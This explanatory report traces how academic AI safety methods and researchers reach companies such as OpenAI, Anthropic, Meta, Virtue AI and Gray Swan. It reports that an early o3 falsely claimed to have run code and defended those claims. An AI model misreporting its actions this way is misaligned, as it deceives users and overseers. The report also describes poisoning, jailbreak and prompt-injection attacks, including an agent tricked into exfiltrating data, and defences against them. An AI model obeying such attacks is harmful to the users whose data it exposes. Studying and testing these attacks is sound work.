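Fellows' methods can also end up in Anthropic's products. Anthropic credits a fellow with a way to block whole classes of attack from only a few examples, and calls it a key part of the safeguards it adds to models that might help someone make weapons. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) probably describes this method. A model writes many variations on each new attack, and the developer trains a filter on them. With one example of each type of attack to work from, the filter cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 240-fold, and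 of less similar ones more than 15-fold.

Less evidence is available about OpenAI. In December 2023 it announced a one-year, $150,000 fellowship for graduate students, with half the money for computing and other research costs, as part of a $10 million grant scheme. A new OpenAI Safety Fellowship began in September 2026 and runs until February, so it has no outcomes yet. Its fellows receive a stipend, mentors and credits for using OpenAI's models, but no access to the company's internal systems (OpenAI, 2026), so they will have to test their methods on models that outsiders can already use.

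### Collin Burns and what a model believes

Collin Burns studied the same question at two employers, using two quite different methods. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wanted to know how people could find out what a model represents as true when they cannot check its answers. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common mistakes, and one trained on human ratings may produce false answers that raters like. In both cases, the model's internal computations might still distinguish true statements from false ones.

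*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search. The method starts with yes-or-no questions, without supplying the correct answers. The researchers write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They run both versions through the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. A probe, a simple formula with adjustable weights, turns each version's activations into a probability that the given answer is correct.

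If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version, the researchers choose the weights that minimize

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

averaged over all the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", this term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the second is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. A probe that always answered 0.5 would satisfy the first term perfectly, but the second term would cost it 0.25. The second term therefore pushes the probe to commit itself.

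A probe could also reach a low loss by detecting which version ends in "Yes" and always labelling that one true. To prevent this, the researchers subtract the average activations of the "Yes" versions from the activations of each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. The method still doesn't identify which of its two groups is the true one, because swapping them leaves the loss unchanged. In their tests, the researchers used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

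Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. Its accuracy varied half as much with the wording of the question. It also stayed accurate when the researchers prompted a model to give wrong answers.

Other researchers soon found problems. Emmons (2023) showed in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* that standard statistical techniques applied to the same pairs of statements did almost as well, so the pairs contributed more than the loss. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that such probes could fail on sentences with "not" added.

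In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind raised a more basic objection, that properties other than truth can also satisfy the loss. A probe that answered 1 and 0 for questions about sport, and 0 and 1 for all others, would be perfectly consistent and confident. In one experiment, the team added "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of movie reviews, and the probe learned to detect the added word instead of whether the review was favourable. A reader could not tell from the probe's output which property it had learned.

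### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns left Berkeley for OpenAI and joined its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. He was lead author on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The study replaced the probe with ordinary training on labelled answers, some of which were labelled incorrectly. A small model stood in for a human supervisor, and a large model stood in for a future AI that knows more than its supervisor.

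The researchers first trained the small model on correct answers to a task and let it label new examples. They then trained the large model on those flawed labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do, which they called the strong ceiling. They scored the result as

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

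Suppose the small model gets 60% of the questions right, and the large model gets 90% after training on correct answers. If the large model scores 75% after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or half of the gap. If it copied the small model's mistakes, it would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

The measure can mislead when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 88% and the ceiling is 90%, a chance difference of one point would change the result by 50 percentage points.

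On language tasks, the large models typically recovered about half the gap. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task OpenAI's own training depends on. On chess puzzles, recovery depended on how far apart the two models were, and it was close to zero with the weakest supervisors.

Results on the language tasks improved when the loss included a term that rewarded the large model for confidence in its own answers, even when these disagreed with the small model's labels. With the largest difference in size between the models, the median recovery rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term resembles the part of the Berkeley loss that pushes the probe toward confident answers. In both cases, the researchers assumed that the model already had more knowledge than its training labels, if any, could provide.

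Burns and his co-authors pointed out two ways their study differs from the real problem. Future models may be very good at imitating human mistakes, whereas GPT-4 was not especially good at imitating a small model's errors. Existing models have also read many people's correct answers to the study's tasks, and no such answers would exist for questions nobody can answer.

OpenAI published code with the paper, and university theorists could work on the problem without access to GPT-4. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Charikar and colleagues proved that, for certain prediction problems, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the average squared difference between their predictions. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and that difference is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

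Burns later moved to Anthropic, where he co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which again works without correct labels. The method searches for a consistent set of answers that the model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on them. It matched training on correct answers at checking mathematical solutions and answering factual questions, and did better than training on paid raters' labels at comparing chatbot replies. It cannot teach a model an arbitrary preference, such as for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model makes that preference stand out.

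*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also uses the measure from the OpenAI study. It describes how Anthropic assigned copies of its Claude model to improve weak-to-strong training on small open models. Human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap, and Claude's methods recovered 97%. The best of these methods gave no significant improvement when the team tried it on one of Anthropic's production models.

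As far as public documents show, no lab has adopted the Berkeley probe as a standard tool. Burns brought OpenAI a question and an idea of what an answer would look like, and OpenAI supplied models that he could not have trained or altered at Berkeley.

### Eric Wallace and Saachi Jain

Eric Wallace's research as a student more closely matched a company's product. At Berkeley he studied how attackers manipulate language models. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that about 100 malicious examples in the training data could make a model react negatively to any phrase the attacker chose.

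At OpenAI he worked on a related weakness. A chatbot reads the developer's instructions, the user's request and material such as web pages as one stream of text. An assistant that summarizes email may therefore obey a message that tells it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues trained a model to put the developer's instructions first, then the user's, then any from outside tools.

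In training examples where a lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher-ranked ones, they rewarded the model for following it. Where the instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The trained version of GPT-3.5 was 63% better at keeping the developer's instructions secret and more than 30% better at resisting attempts to break its safety rules, though its training had not included such attempts. As a side effect, it sometimes refused harmless requests.

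OpenAI used the method in GPT-4o mini three months later. That is unusually fast for this field, and commercial demand may help explain it, since businesses won't build on a model that strangers can redirect.

Saachi Jain holds the most senior post of the former students. She did her doctorate at MIT under Aleksander Madry, who also moved to OpenAI, and studied how deep-learning models represent data and how to identify their biases. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), Jain, Lawrence and colleagues looked for patterns in the images that a classifier got wrong. They trained a second, simple classifier to separate the first one's errors from its successes, and used it to describe the errors in words. The method might reveal, for instance, that a model that usually recognizes cats often misses cats photographed outdoors.

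She then led OpenAI's safety training team, which teaches models to reason about safety and to be reliable. She co-authored *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which describes a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier training taught a model to decide whether a request was harmful and then either answer or refuse. The newer method assesses the answer itself, so the model can give general information to a user who asks about dangerous chemistry while leaving out details that would help to cause harm. The link with her thesis is a general interest in where models go wrong.

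In July 2026 Jain became OpenAI's interim head of safety systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. She reports to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, who co-authored Perez's DeepMind paper.

### What happens when a team closes

A lab can close the safety team a student joins. OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, five months after the weak-to-strong paper, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Sources told *Fortune* that the company had never delivered the promised share (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the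 most dangerous kind of AI*).

At least four of the twelve people who wrote the weak-to-strong paper (Burns, Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Pavel Izmailov) later worked at Anthropic, and Izmailov has since become a professor at New York University. Others stayed at OpenAI, including Manas Joglekar, who later worked on deliberative alignment with Barak. OpenAI kept the people whose next project served its current models, while much of the work on supervising a stronger model continued at Anthropic. OpenAI has not said that it used weak-to-strong training in any released model.

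OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, had studied at Berkeley, where he worked on training software agents to pursue a goal without exceeding a fixed limit on harm. The team mainly explained the company's mission to staff and the public, though Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* describes it as an apparent successor to Superalignment. OpenAI therefore probably lost few technical methods by closing it. Achiam became the company's chief futurist and resigned in July.

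Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, also left that month, as OpenAI put its safety and research teams under Glaese. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen presented the merger as a way to involve safety staff earlier in decisions about models. It may do that, but it also makes one executive responsible for both safety and research progress.

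Heidecke and his predecessor, Lilian Weng, both co-authored the instruction hierarchy paper. After Weng left to co-found the startup Thinking Machines Lab, OpenAI kept training its models to rank instructions. By then the method was part of the company's training process and no longer depended on any one author.

People also move in the other direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that OpenAI hired its head of preparedness from Anthropic in February 2026. When labs recruit from each other, know-how spreads between them, so a student's method may reach several companies even if each is secretive.

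### The dispute over joining a lab

People who want to reduce the risks of AI disagree about whether safety researchers should work for companies that are building ever stronger models. Supporters say that joining gives researchers access to models they could not work on elsewhere. Burns, for example, could not have trained GPT-4 on weak labels at Berkeley, because OpenAI does not release the model. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI in 2026, argues more broadly that decisions inside the companies, which outsiders cannot see, will matter more to the future of AI than most people realize.

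Critics reply that safety work often improves the product, which helps the lab grow. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed partly as a safety method, made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. The instruction hierarchy made OpenAI's models more useful to businesses. The full title of the weak-to-strong paper refers to eliciting "strong capabilities". Critics add that a visible safety team gives a company a reason to continue developing AI, even if the team has no solution for the most dangerous future models.

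Some supporters argue that new recruits can still raise safety's share of research even when many of them drift into capability work. Suppose an industry has 10,000 researchers making models stronger and 1,000 making them safer. If 500 people join and half go to each side, the ratio falls from 10 to 1 to about 8 to 1. The same applies to one person's time. With these invented numbers, a recruit improves the ratio as long as more than one-eleventh of their work, about 9%, really serves safety and the rest makes models stronger.

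Few critics would put the safety share of a lab researcher's work below 9%, but many think this share is the wrong measure. They argue that if nobody yet knows how to control a very capable system, and the solution needs years of thought more than extra staff, then any work that brings such a system closer leaves less time to find a solution, so even a small contribution to capabilities does harm. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether safety research can keep pace if it has enough people and chips, or whether the companies need to slow down.

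Critics also doubt that a newcomer can influence a lab. The heads of OpenAI's Superalignment team had far more authority than any recent graduate but could not get the computing power they wanted. Hashim compares experts who join AI companies with regulators who move between an agency and the industry it polices, and worries that incentives may shift the experts' judgement too gradually for them or anyone else to notice.

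The cases in this section suggest that whether a lab adopts a student's work depends on the method. OpenAI quickly adopted work that solved a problem with its current products, such as ranking instructions. Work on models that did not yet exist was more vulnerable when the company's priorities changed, and its best prospects were at another lab. A student who works on attacks or refusals can therefore expect a lab to use the results. A student who studies future systems takes a bigger risk, and should find out before accepting an offer how much computing power the team has and who can take it away.

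Some researchers give public reasons for leaving. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in a letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September over the risk of human extinction. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic in October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

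Critics can read these resignations as evidence that insiders fail to change a lab, but people may also take an insider's warning more seriously than an outsider's. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's post, and that the heads of several AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown.

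## Safety companies founded by academics

Professors and students who found a startup can sell a method to several developers and help customers who can't get it to work, whereas those who join a lab take their methods to one company. A startup could therefore reach many developers, as a paper does, and also provide help that a developer would otherwise have to hire someone for, provided the startup stays independent. Virtue AI, the best-documented recent example, did this for about two years, until one of its customers hired three of its four founders.

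### What a developer buys

A university red-teaming study ends once researchers have shown that an attack works, but a developer has to repeat the test on every new version of a model. According to 雷峰网's *为什么是 Virtue AI？*, a Chinese article from July 2026 that relies largely on the founders' account, companies asked Virtue AI how to test a system before launch, protect it afterwards, trace a fault and satisfy an auditor.

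The startup replaces the study's fixed list of attacks with software that writes new ones, sends them to the customer's model and grades the replies. Once a fixed list is public, a developer may train on it, deliberately or not, and a good score may then mean only that the model has learned the test prompts.

Developers also buy filters, often called guardrails. A filter is a separate, smaller model that reads each request and answer and blocks the harmful ones. The developer can install it without retraining the main model, and the startup can update it when new attacks appear. The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful requests but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocked requests are harmless.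 A product manager would probably reject this filter, even though a paper might present 95% and 1% as good results.

A startup may also license a private test set to developers, who can then compare models on questions the models haven't seen, or write up its findings for a system card. Readers have more reason to trust an outside tester's results than the developer's own, though the developer usually pays for both.

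The startup learns from its customers in return. Bank staff worry about regulators and client data, while model developers face new attacks before other businesses do. According to 雷峰网, these attacks included prompt injection, which uses planted instructions that Wallace's instruction hierarchy trains a model to ignore. A university group rarely sees such failures in unreleased models or in systems connected to a company's real mailboxes. If its contracts allow, the startup can use what it learns from one lab to improve its tests for the next, so some know-how passes between labs that would not share it directly.

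Much of this work stays confidential. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company includes summaries of outside assessments in its system cards and supports testers in publishing more detail after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. Some developers disclose less. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company preferred not to identify its outside evaluators, while OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes and three independent organisations. Startups also withhold some of their attacks, because a developer that knew them all in advance could prepare for them. Outsiders may therefore see a success rate without the attacks that produced it or the changes that followed.

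### From a test suite to Virtue AI

Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo, the two professors who went to Meta in July, had founded Virtue AI in 2024 with Dawn Song of Berkeley and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford. Li became chief executive. The investor Lightspeed's page *Virtue AI* lists Guestrin as chief scientist, Koyejo as chief responsible AI officer and Song as a board director.

Li, Song and Koyejo had already worked together on *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a large public test of the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It covered eight areas, including toxic language, stereotypes, privacy, fairness and resistance to adversarial attacks. In most areas, the researchers started with standard tests and then made the conditions harder. For toxicity, for example, they wrote 33 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and had the GPT models generate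 about 1,200 difficult user prompts.

The probability of a toxic answer stayed below 32% on ordinary prompts but rose to almost 100% with the adversarial prompts. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but easier to mislead with hostile instructions, possibly because it follows instructions more precisely. Both models could also leak email addresses from their training data.

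The group also found that attacks developed on small open models worked on GPT-4. One attack built against Alpaca, an open model, succeeded against GPT-4 89.2% of the time on a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing. A university team without access to a frontier model could therefore find some of its weaknesses cheaply, which made the work easier to turn into a business.

In April 2025, Virtue AI announced $30 million in funding over two rounds, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Walden Catalyst Ventures. It said that its technology built on an award-winning paper by its founders that the US National Security Agency had recognized, which is probably *DecodingTrust*. The company was selling three products:

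- VirtueRed tests AI systems automatically in more than 320 categories of risk. SiliconANGLE's *Virtue AI raises $30M in funding for its AI safety tools* (2025) reports that it uses over 100 testing algorithms and also flags filters that are too strict.
- VirtueGuard is a set of filters for text, images, audio, video and code in more than 90 languages.
- VirtueAgent interprets a customer's own security policies and the regulations that apply to it.

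The company claimed that its filters were over 30 times faster than unnamed alternatives and performed 40% to 50% better. These are marketing figures and are hard to judge without an independent comparison.

Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* (2025) reported that the company had 20 employees and that its customers included Uber, the software company Glean and several frontier labs. Lightspeed, one of Virtue AI's investors, had also invested in Anthropic. Such overlaps are common in venture capital, but an investor may then profit from both a lab and the company that tests it.

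By March 2026, Virtue AI had moved from testing chatbots to testing agents, models that can use software and take actions. It built more than 50 simulated workplaces, including imitations of Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, where its attacking agents could try to trick a customer's agent without touching real data. In one scenario, a malicious Slack message causes an agent to transfer data out of a customer database. A test that checks one answer at a time may miss such an attack, because each step can look reasonable. TechIntelPro's *Virtue AI Launches Agent ForgingGround for Enterprise-Scale AI Red-Teaming* (2026), which relays the company's notice, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA among Virtue AI's partners.

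### Meta's team hire

雷峰网 reports that before Meta hired people from Virtue AI, the two companies had a strategic partnership and Meta used the startup's products for some time. Meta then became interested in the whole team because Meta was developing personalized agents that would act for its users. Other companies also expressed interest in buying the startup.

In June 2026, Li, Song, Koyejo and some of their staff agreed to join Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to an internal memo cited in Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, Li and Song would report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the group, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, head of Meta's research lab FAIR. Guestrin was not among the recruits, and neither side disclosed the terms.

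This was a team hire, in which a company hires a startup's founders and staff without buying the startup. In an acquisition, the buyer takes over the startup's code, patents, contracts and obligations to customers. After a team hire, these stay with the startup, which may have lost the people who can serve its customers. The hiring company may also pay to license the technology or compensate the investors. Meta had hired the team of another startup, Dreamer, in March, and Bloomberg's *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026) reports that Dreamer's backers would get their money back. It is not public whether Virtue AI's investors did.

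Hiring a team can also attract less attention from competition regulators than buying a company, but the difference is shrinking. In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, an AI startup, counted as a merger, though it allowed the deal.

OpenAI and Anthropic had the most to lose, because they had let Virtue AI test their systems and the people who ran the company now worked for a competitor. A bank could look for another supplier. Confidentiality agreements normally bind people after they change jobs, but those people still know which attacks worked on a rival's model. 雷峰网 reports that before accepting, the team considered its responsibility to existing customers and whether it could stay together, keep its freedom to do research and influence Meta's main products.

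Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops For Fourth Session* reported that it was unclear at the time whether Virtue AI would continue as an independent company. None of the coverage of the deal or its end names anyone who took over the contracts.

On 2 October, Meta said it was letting the recruits go. In *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, Gold (2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson blamed clashing work styles and said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". Meta's explanation doesn't specify whether the dispute was about management, research or the safety of a particular product. People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* names Li, Song and Koyejo among those leaving. Gold says they stayed four months, but Axios had reported the hire only 99 days earlier.

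The founders' worry about staying together seems justified, since Meta split them between two executives from the start. Their influence on Meta's core systems is unknown, and three months is little time to rebuild a testing process inside a large company. Singh and Agrawal's patent study suggests that a recruit's know-how stays mostly with the recruit and a few close colleagues. If that holds here, Meta kept little of the founders' know-how. If it kept more, that probably came from its earlier use of Virtue AI's software as an ordinary customer.

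### Gray Swan AI

Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon founded Gray Swan AI with Andy Zou, a doctoral student there, and launched it publicly in 2024. The year before, they had shown in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) that a computer could automatically find strings of apparent nonsense that made chatbots comply with harmful requests. They found the strings on open models, and some also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and, much less often, Anthropic's Claude.

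The company's defensive method comes from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024). Circuit breaking does not rely on refusals. It changes what happens inside the model when it begins to produce harmful text, whatever the request looked like. The researchers collect harmful examples and harmless ones, keep a copy of the original model for comparison, and train the new model to minimize

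loss = a · max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) on harmful text + b · ‖h_new − h_old‖ on harmless text

Here h_old and h_new are the activations of the original and the new model on the same text, and a and b are weights that change during training. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the original activations on a harmful text were (3, 4), the first term is at its maximum when the new ones are also (3, 4) and is 0 when they are (4, −3). In the second case, the model can no longer continue the harmful text coherently. The second term penalizes any change on harmless text, so the model stays useful.

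The researchers tested circuit breaking on two small open models with a range of attacks. The attacks' average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on a version of Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on a version of Llama 3, while scores on a standard test of conversation fell by less than 1%. Gray Swan also built a model called Cygnet, which combined circuit breaking with other defences.

Later tests were much less favourable:

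- In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Schwinn and Geisler attacked the numbers that represent the input text instead of the text itself. After a few simple changes to an existing attack, they succeeded every time. Only someone with a copy of the model can do this, so the result matters most for open models.
- *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) used experienced human testers who spread a harmful request over several messages. They succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences, including Gray Swan's, that had kept automated attacks in single messages to below 10%.
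- In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, one of them circuit breaking. They broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

The first two papers appeared within months of the method's publication because the researchers had released their code and models. Customers of a startup that kept its defence secret might never have learned about these weaknesses. The method is still useful, since a defence that stops routine attacks makes a system harder to attack, but the results rule out using it alone.

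Frontier labs have bought Gray Swan's attack testing more visibly than its defence. The company runs an online arena in which members of the public compete to break AI models, often for prize money. This gives developers attacks from thousands of strangers and gives Gray Swan material for new tests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition against 22 AI agents that drew 1.8 million attempts, of which 60,000 succeeded, the figure Bengio and colleagues cite. Almost every agent broke its rules in most scenarios within 100 attempts, and larger or more capable models were not much safer.

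As part of the outside red teaming described in its *o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI worked with Gray Swan to let people attack o1 in Gray Swan's arena. About 6% of attempts succeeded against o1, compared with 3.5% against the older GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the difference to o1 giving longer and more detailed answers once an attacker got past its refusals.

Anthropic used a Gray Swan test of prompt injection for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, about 34% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rate for 100 attempts would have been about 99%. The lower figure suggests that some of the test's scenarios were much harder to attack than others. Because the success rate rose with the number of attempts, a buyer should ask how many a tester allowed before relying on a low percentage.

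### Kolter's two roles

Kolter also helps oversee OpenAI, one of Gray Swan's customers. He joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and a month later became chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a model's release. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, he sat on the board of the nonprofit foundation and attended the company's board meetings as an observer.

Kolter has a conflict of interest because the committee judges evidence that may come from Gray Swan, a company he co-founded. A favourable report from Gray Swan would help OpenAI release a model, and a contract with OpenAI would help Gray Swan. Kolter could also find it awkward to question his former students' tests in front of the committee. Rival labs have a different concern, because Gray Swan also tests Anthropic's models while one of its founders oversees OpenAI, a direct competitor.

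Defenders of the arrangement can point out that few people understand attacks on AI models well enough to chair such a committee, and that many of them have worked with the labs. Kolter's research has also exposed flaws in OpenAI's products, which is some evidence of his independence. Excluding everyone with a commercial interest would make OpenAI's overseers less able to spot a weak test.

OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy for directors in March 2024, before Kolter joined. Such policies usually require a director to declare the interest and take no part in decisions about the other company. OpenAI and Kolter do not appear to have published how they apply the policy to Gray Swan, such as whether he leaves the room when the committee discusses the company's results or who approves its contracts. The passage on the arena in the o1 card does not mention his connection with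 the company. In 2025 he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or delayed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

Christiano's recusals, by contrast, are public, and OpenAI could easily publish a similar statement from Kolter. OpenAI could also name Gray Swan's founders in any system card that relies on the company's tests, and let another committee member lead the discussion of those tests.

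### Startups bought by security firms

Yaron Singer, a computer scientist at Harvard, founded Robust Intelligence in 2019 with his former student Kojin Oshiba. The company sold automated tests for AI models and a filter for models in use. The networking and security company Cisco announced in August 2024 that it would buy the company for an undisclosed price. In January 2025, Cisco launched AI Defense, a product that used Robust Intelligence's technology. The group continued to publish under Cisco, and reported that same month that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts from a public test set.

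Researchers from ETH Zurich founded Invariant Labs, which protected AI agents. Snyk, a software security company, bought it in June 2025 on undisclosed terms. Some of Invariant's founders had co-written *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a prompt injection benchmark with 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email, and 629 security tests. The American and British AI safety institutes used it to test an Anthropic model. Its code is public, so anyone can still run it whatever Snyk does with Invariant's products.

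Lakera, also in Zurich, is a weaker example of a company founded by academics because its founders came mainly from industry. It attracted attention with Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password, and used their attempts to improve its filter. Check Point, an Israeli security company, announced in September 2025 that it would buy Lakera, again without publishing the price.

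Companies also buy safety startups that did not come out of universities. In December 2025, the software company Red Hat bought Chatterbox Labs, a British firm founded in 2011 that tests models and makes filters. Security firms buy these startups because their existing customers are adopting AI, and they want to sell the filter to as many of them as possible. These purchases spread a method among banks, retailers and hospitals, but they don't bring frontier labs closer to using it in training. Frontier labs may even buy less of the product, since it now has to suit thousands of ordinary businesses.

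### Transluce

In October 2024, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher at MIT, launched Transluce, a nonprofit that builds open tools for understanding AI systems. Steinhardt had co-written Burns's paper on what models represent as true. One early Transluce tool used models to describe what individual units inside a language model respond to. Another, Docent, helps researchers search long records of an agent's actions for unexpected behaviour.

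Transluce also tests unreleased models. In April 2025 it reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have taken actions it had not, such as running code on a laptop, and defended these claims when users questioned them. Transluce published the details, whereas a commercial tester might have had to let its client decide whether to do so. But Transluce could study the model only because OpenAI gave it access before release, and a lab that dislikes a tester's findings can refuse access to later models.

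A lab can't buy a nonprofit the way Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, because a nonprofit has no shares to sell and American law generally requires a charity's assets to stay in charitable use. A lab can still hire the nonprofit's staff. Published code would remain available if they left, but someone would have to maintain it.

### Many customers or one employer

| Organisation | Academic roots | What happened | Who can use the work now |
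|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue AI | Berkeley, Stanford, Illinois | Meta hired three founders and other staff in June 2026 and let them go in October; terms undisclosed | Anyone, for the public test suite; unclear for the products |
| Gray Swan AI | Carnegie Mellon | Sells to several developers | Customers, and anyone for the published method |
| Robust Intelligence | Harvard | Cisco purchase, announced August 2024; price undisclosed | Cisco's customers |
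| Invariant Labs | ETH Zurich | Snyk purchase, June 2025; terms undisclosed | Snyk's customers, and anyone for AgentDojo |
| Lakera | Few | Check Point purchase, announced September 2025; price undisclosed | Check Point's customers |
| Transluce | Berkeley, MIT | Remains a nonprofit | Anyone, for the open tools |

A startup spreads a method across frontier labs when several labs can use it without one person's continued help. Gray Swan's arena comes closest to this because thousands of players supply the attacks and each lab receives results for its own models. AgentDojo achieved something similar without being sold. Virtue AI's customers depended more on its founders because new attacks on agents required constant research, and Meta wanted to hire that expertise.

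Virtue AI delayed Meta's hiring of its founders by about two years. If Meta had recruited them directly from their universities in 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Uber could not have bought their work in the meantime. Those companies therefore benefited from the delay, even though it ended badly for them.

Contracts can reduce that risk. Many business contracts let a customer withdraw if its supplier changes owner, but hiring the supplier's team does not change its owner, so it may not trigger the clause. A lab that relies on a startup's tests could ask for the right to cancel, and to have its data deleted, if named researchers leave. It could also pay for the startup to deposit its test software with a third party, which would release it to customers if the startup stopped supporting it. A foundation that funds such a company could more simply require it to publish a usable version of each test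 after a fixed period.

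## Safety methods that reached the labs without their authors

A lab can adopt a safety method without hiring its authors or buying anything from them, if their published paper, code or data gives the lab's engineers enough to work with. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a way to train a model on people's preferences, is the best-documented case against the claim that methods spread mainly through hiring. A Stanford group published it in May 2023. By July 2024, Meta had used it to train its Llama 3 models, and none of the authors had joined the company.

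### How direct preference optimization works

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to score answers in line with people's choices between pairs of answers. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This stage takes a lot of computation and is often unstable, partly because the language model has to write new answers throughout. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to pursue the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

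Their derivation starts with the usual assumption about how scores relate to choices. If r is an answer's score, the probability that a person prefers answer w to answer l is

P(w preferred to l) = σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The next step is to ask which model would earn the highest average score after the penalty for drifting. That problem has an exact solution:

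π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π(y) is the probability that the ideal model gives to answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Z is a sum over every possible answer to the request, which makes the probabilities add up to 1 and which nobody can compute. Solving the equation for the score gives

r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

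Z is the same for two answers to one request, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is how much more or less probable the model has made each answer, which is easy to calculate. Putting this difference into the first formula gives the loss:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] )

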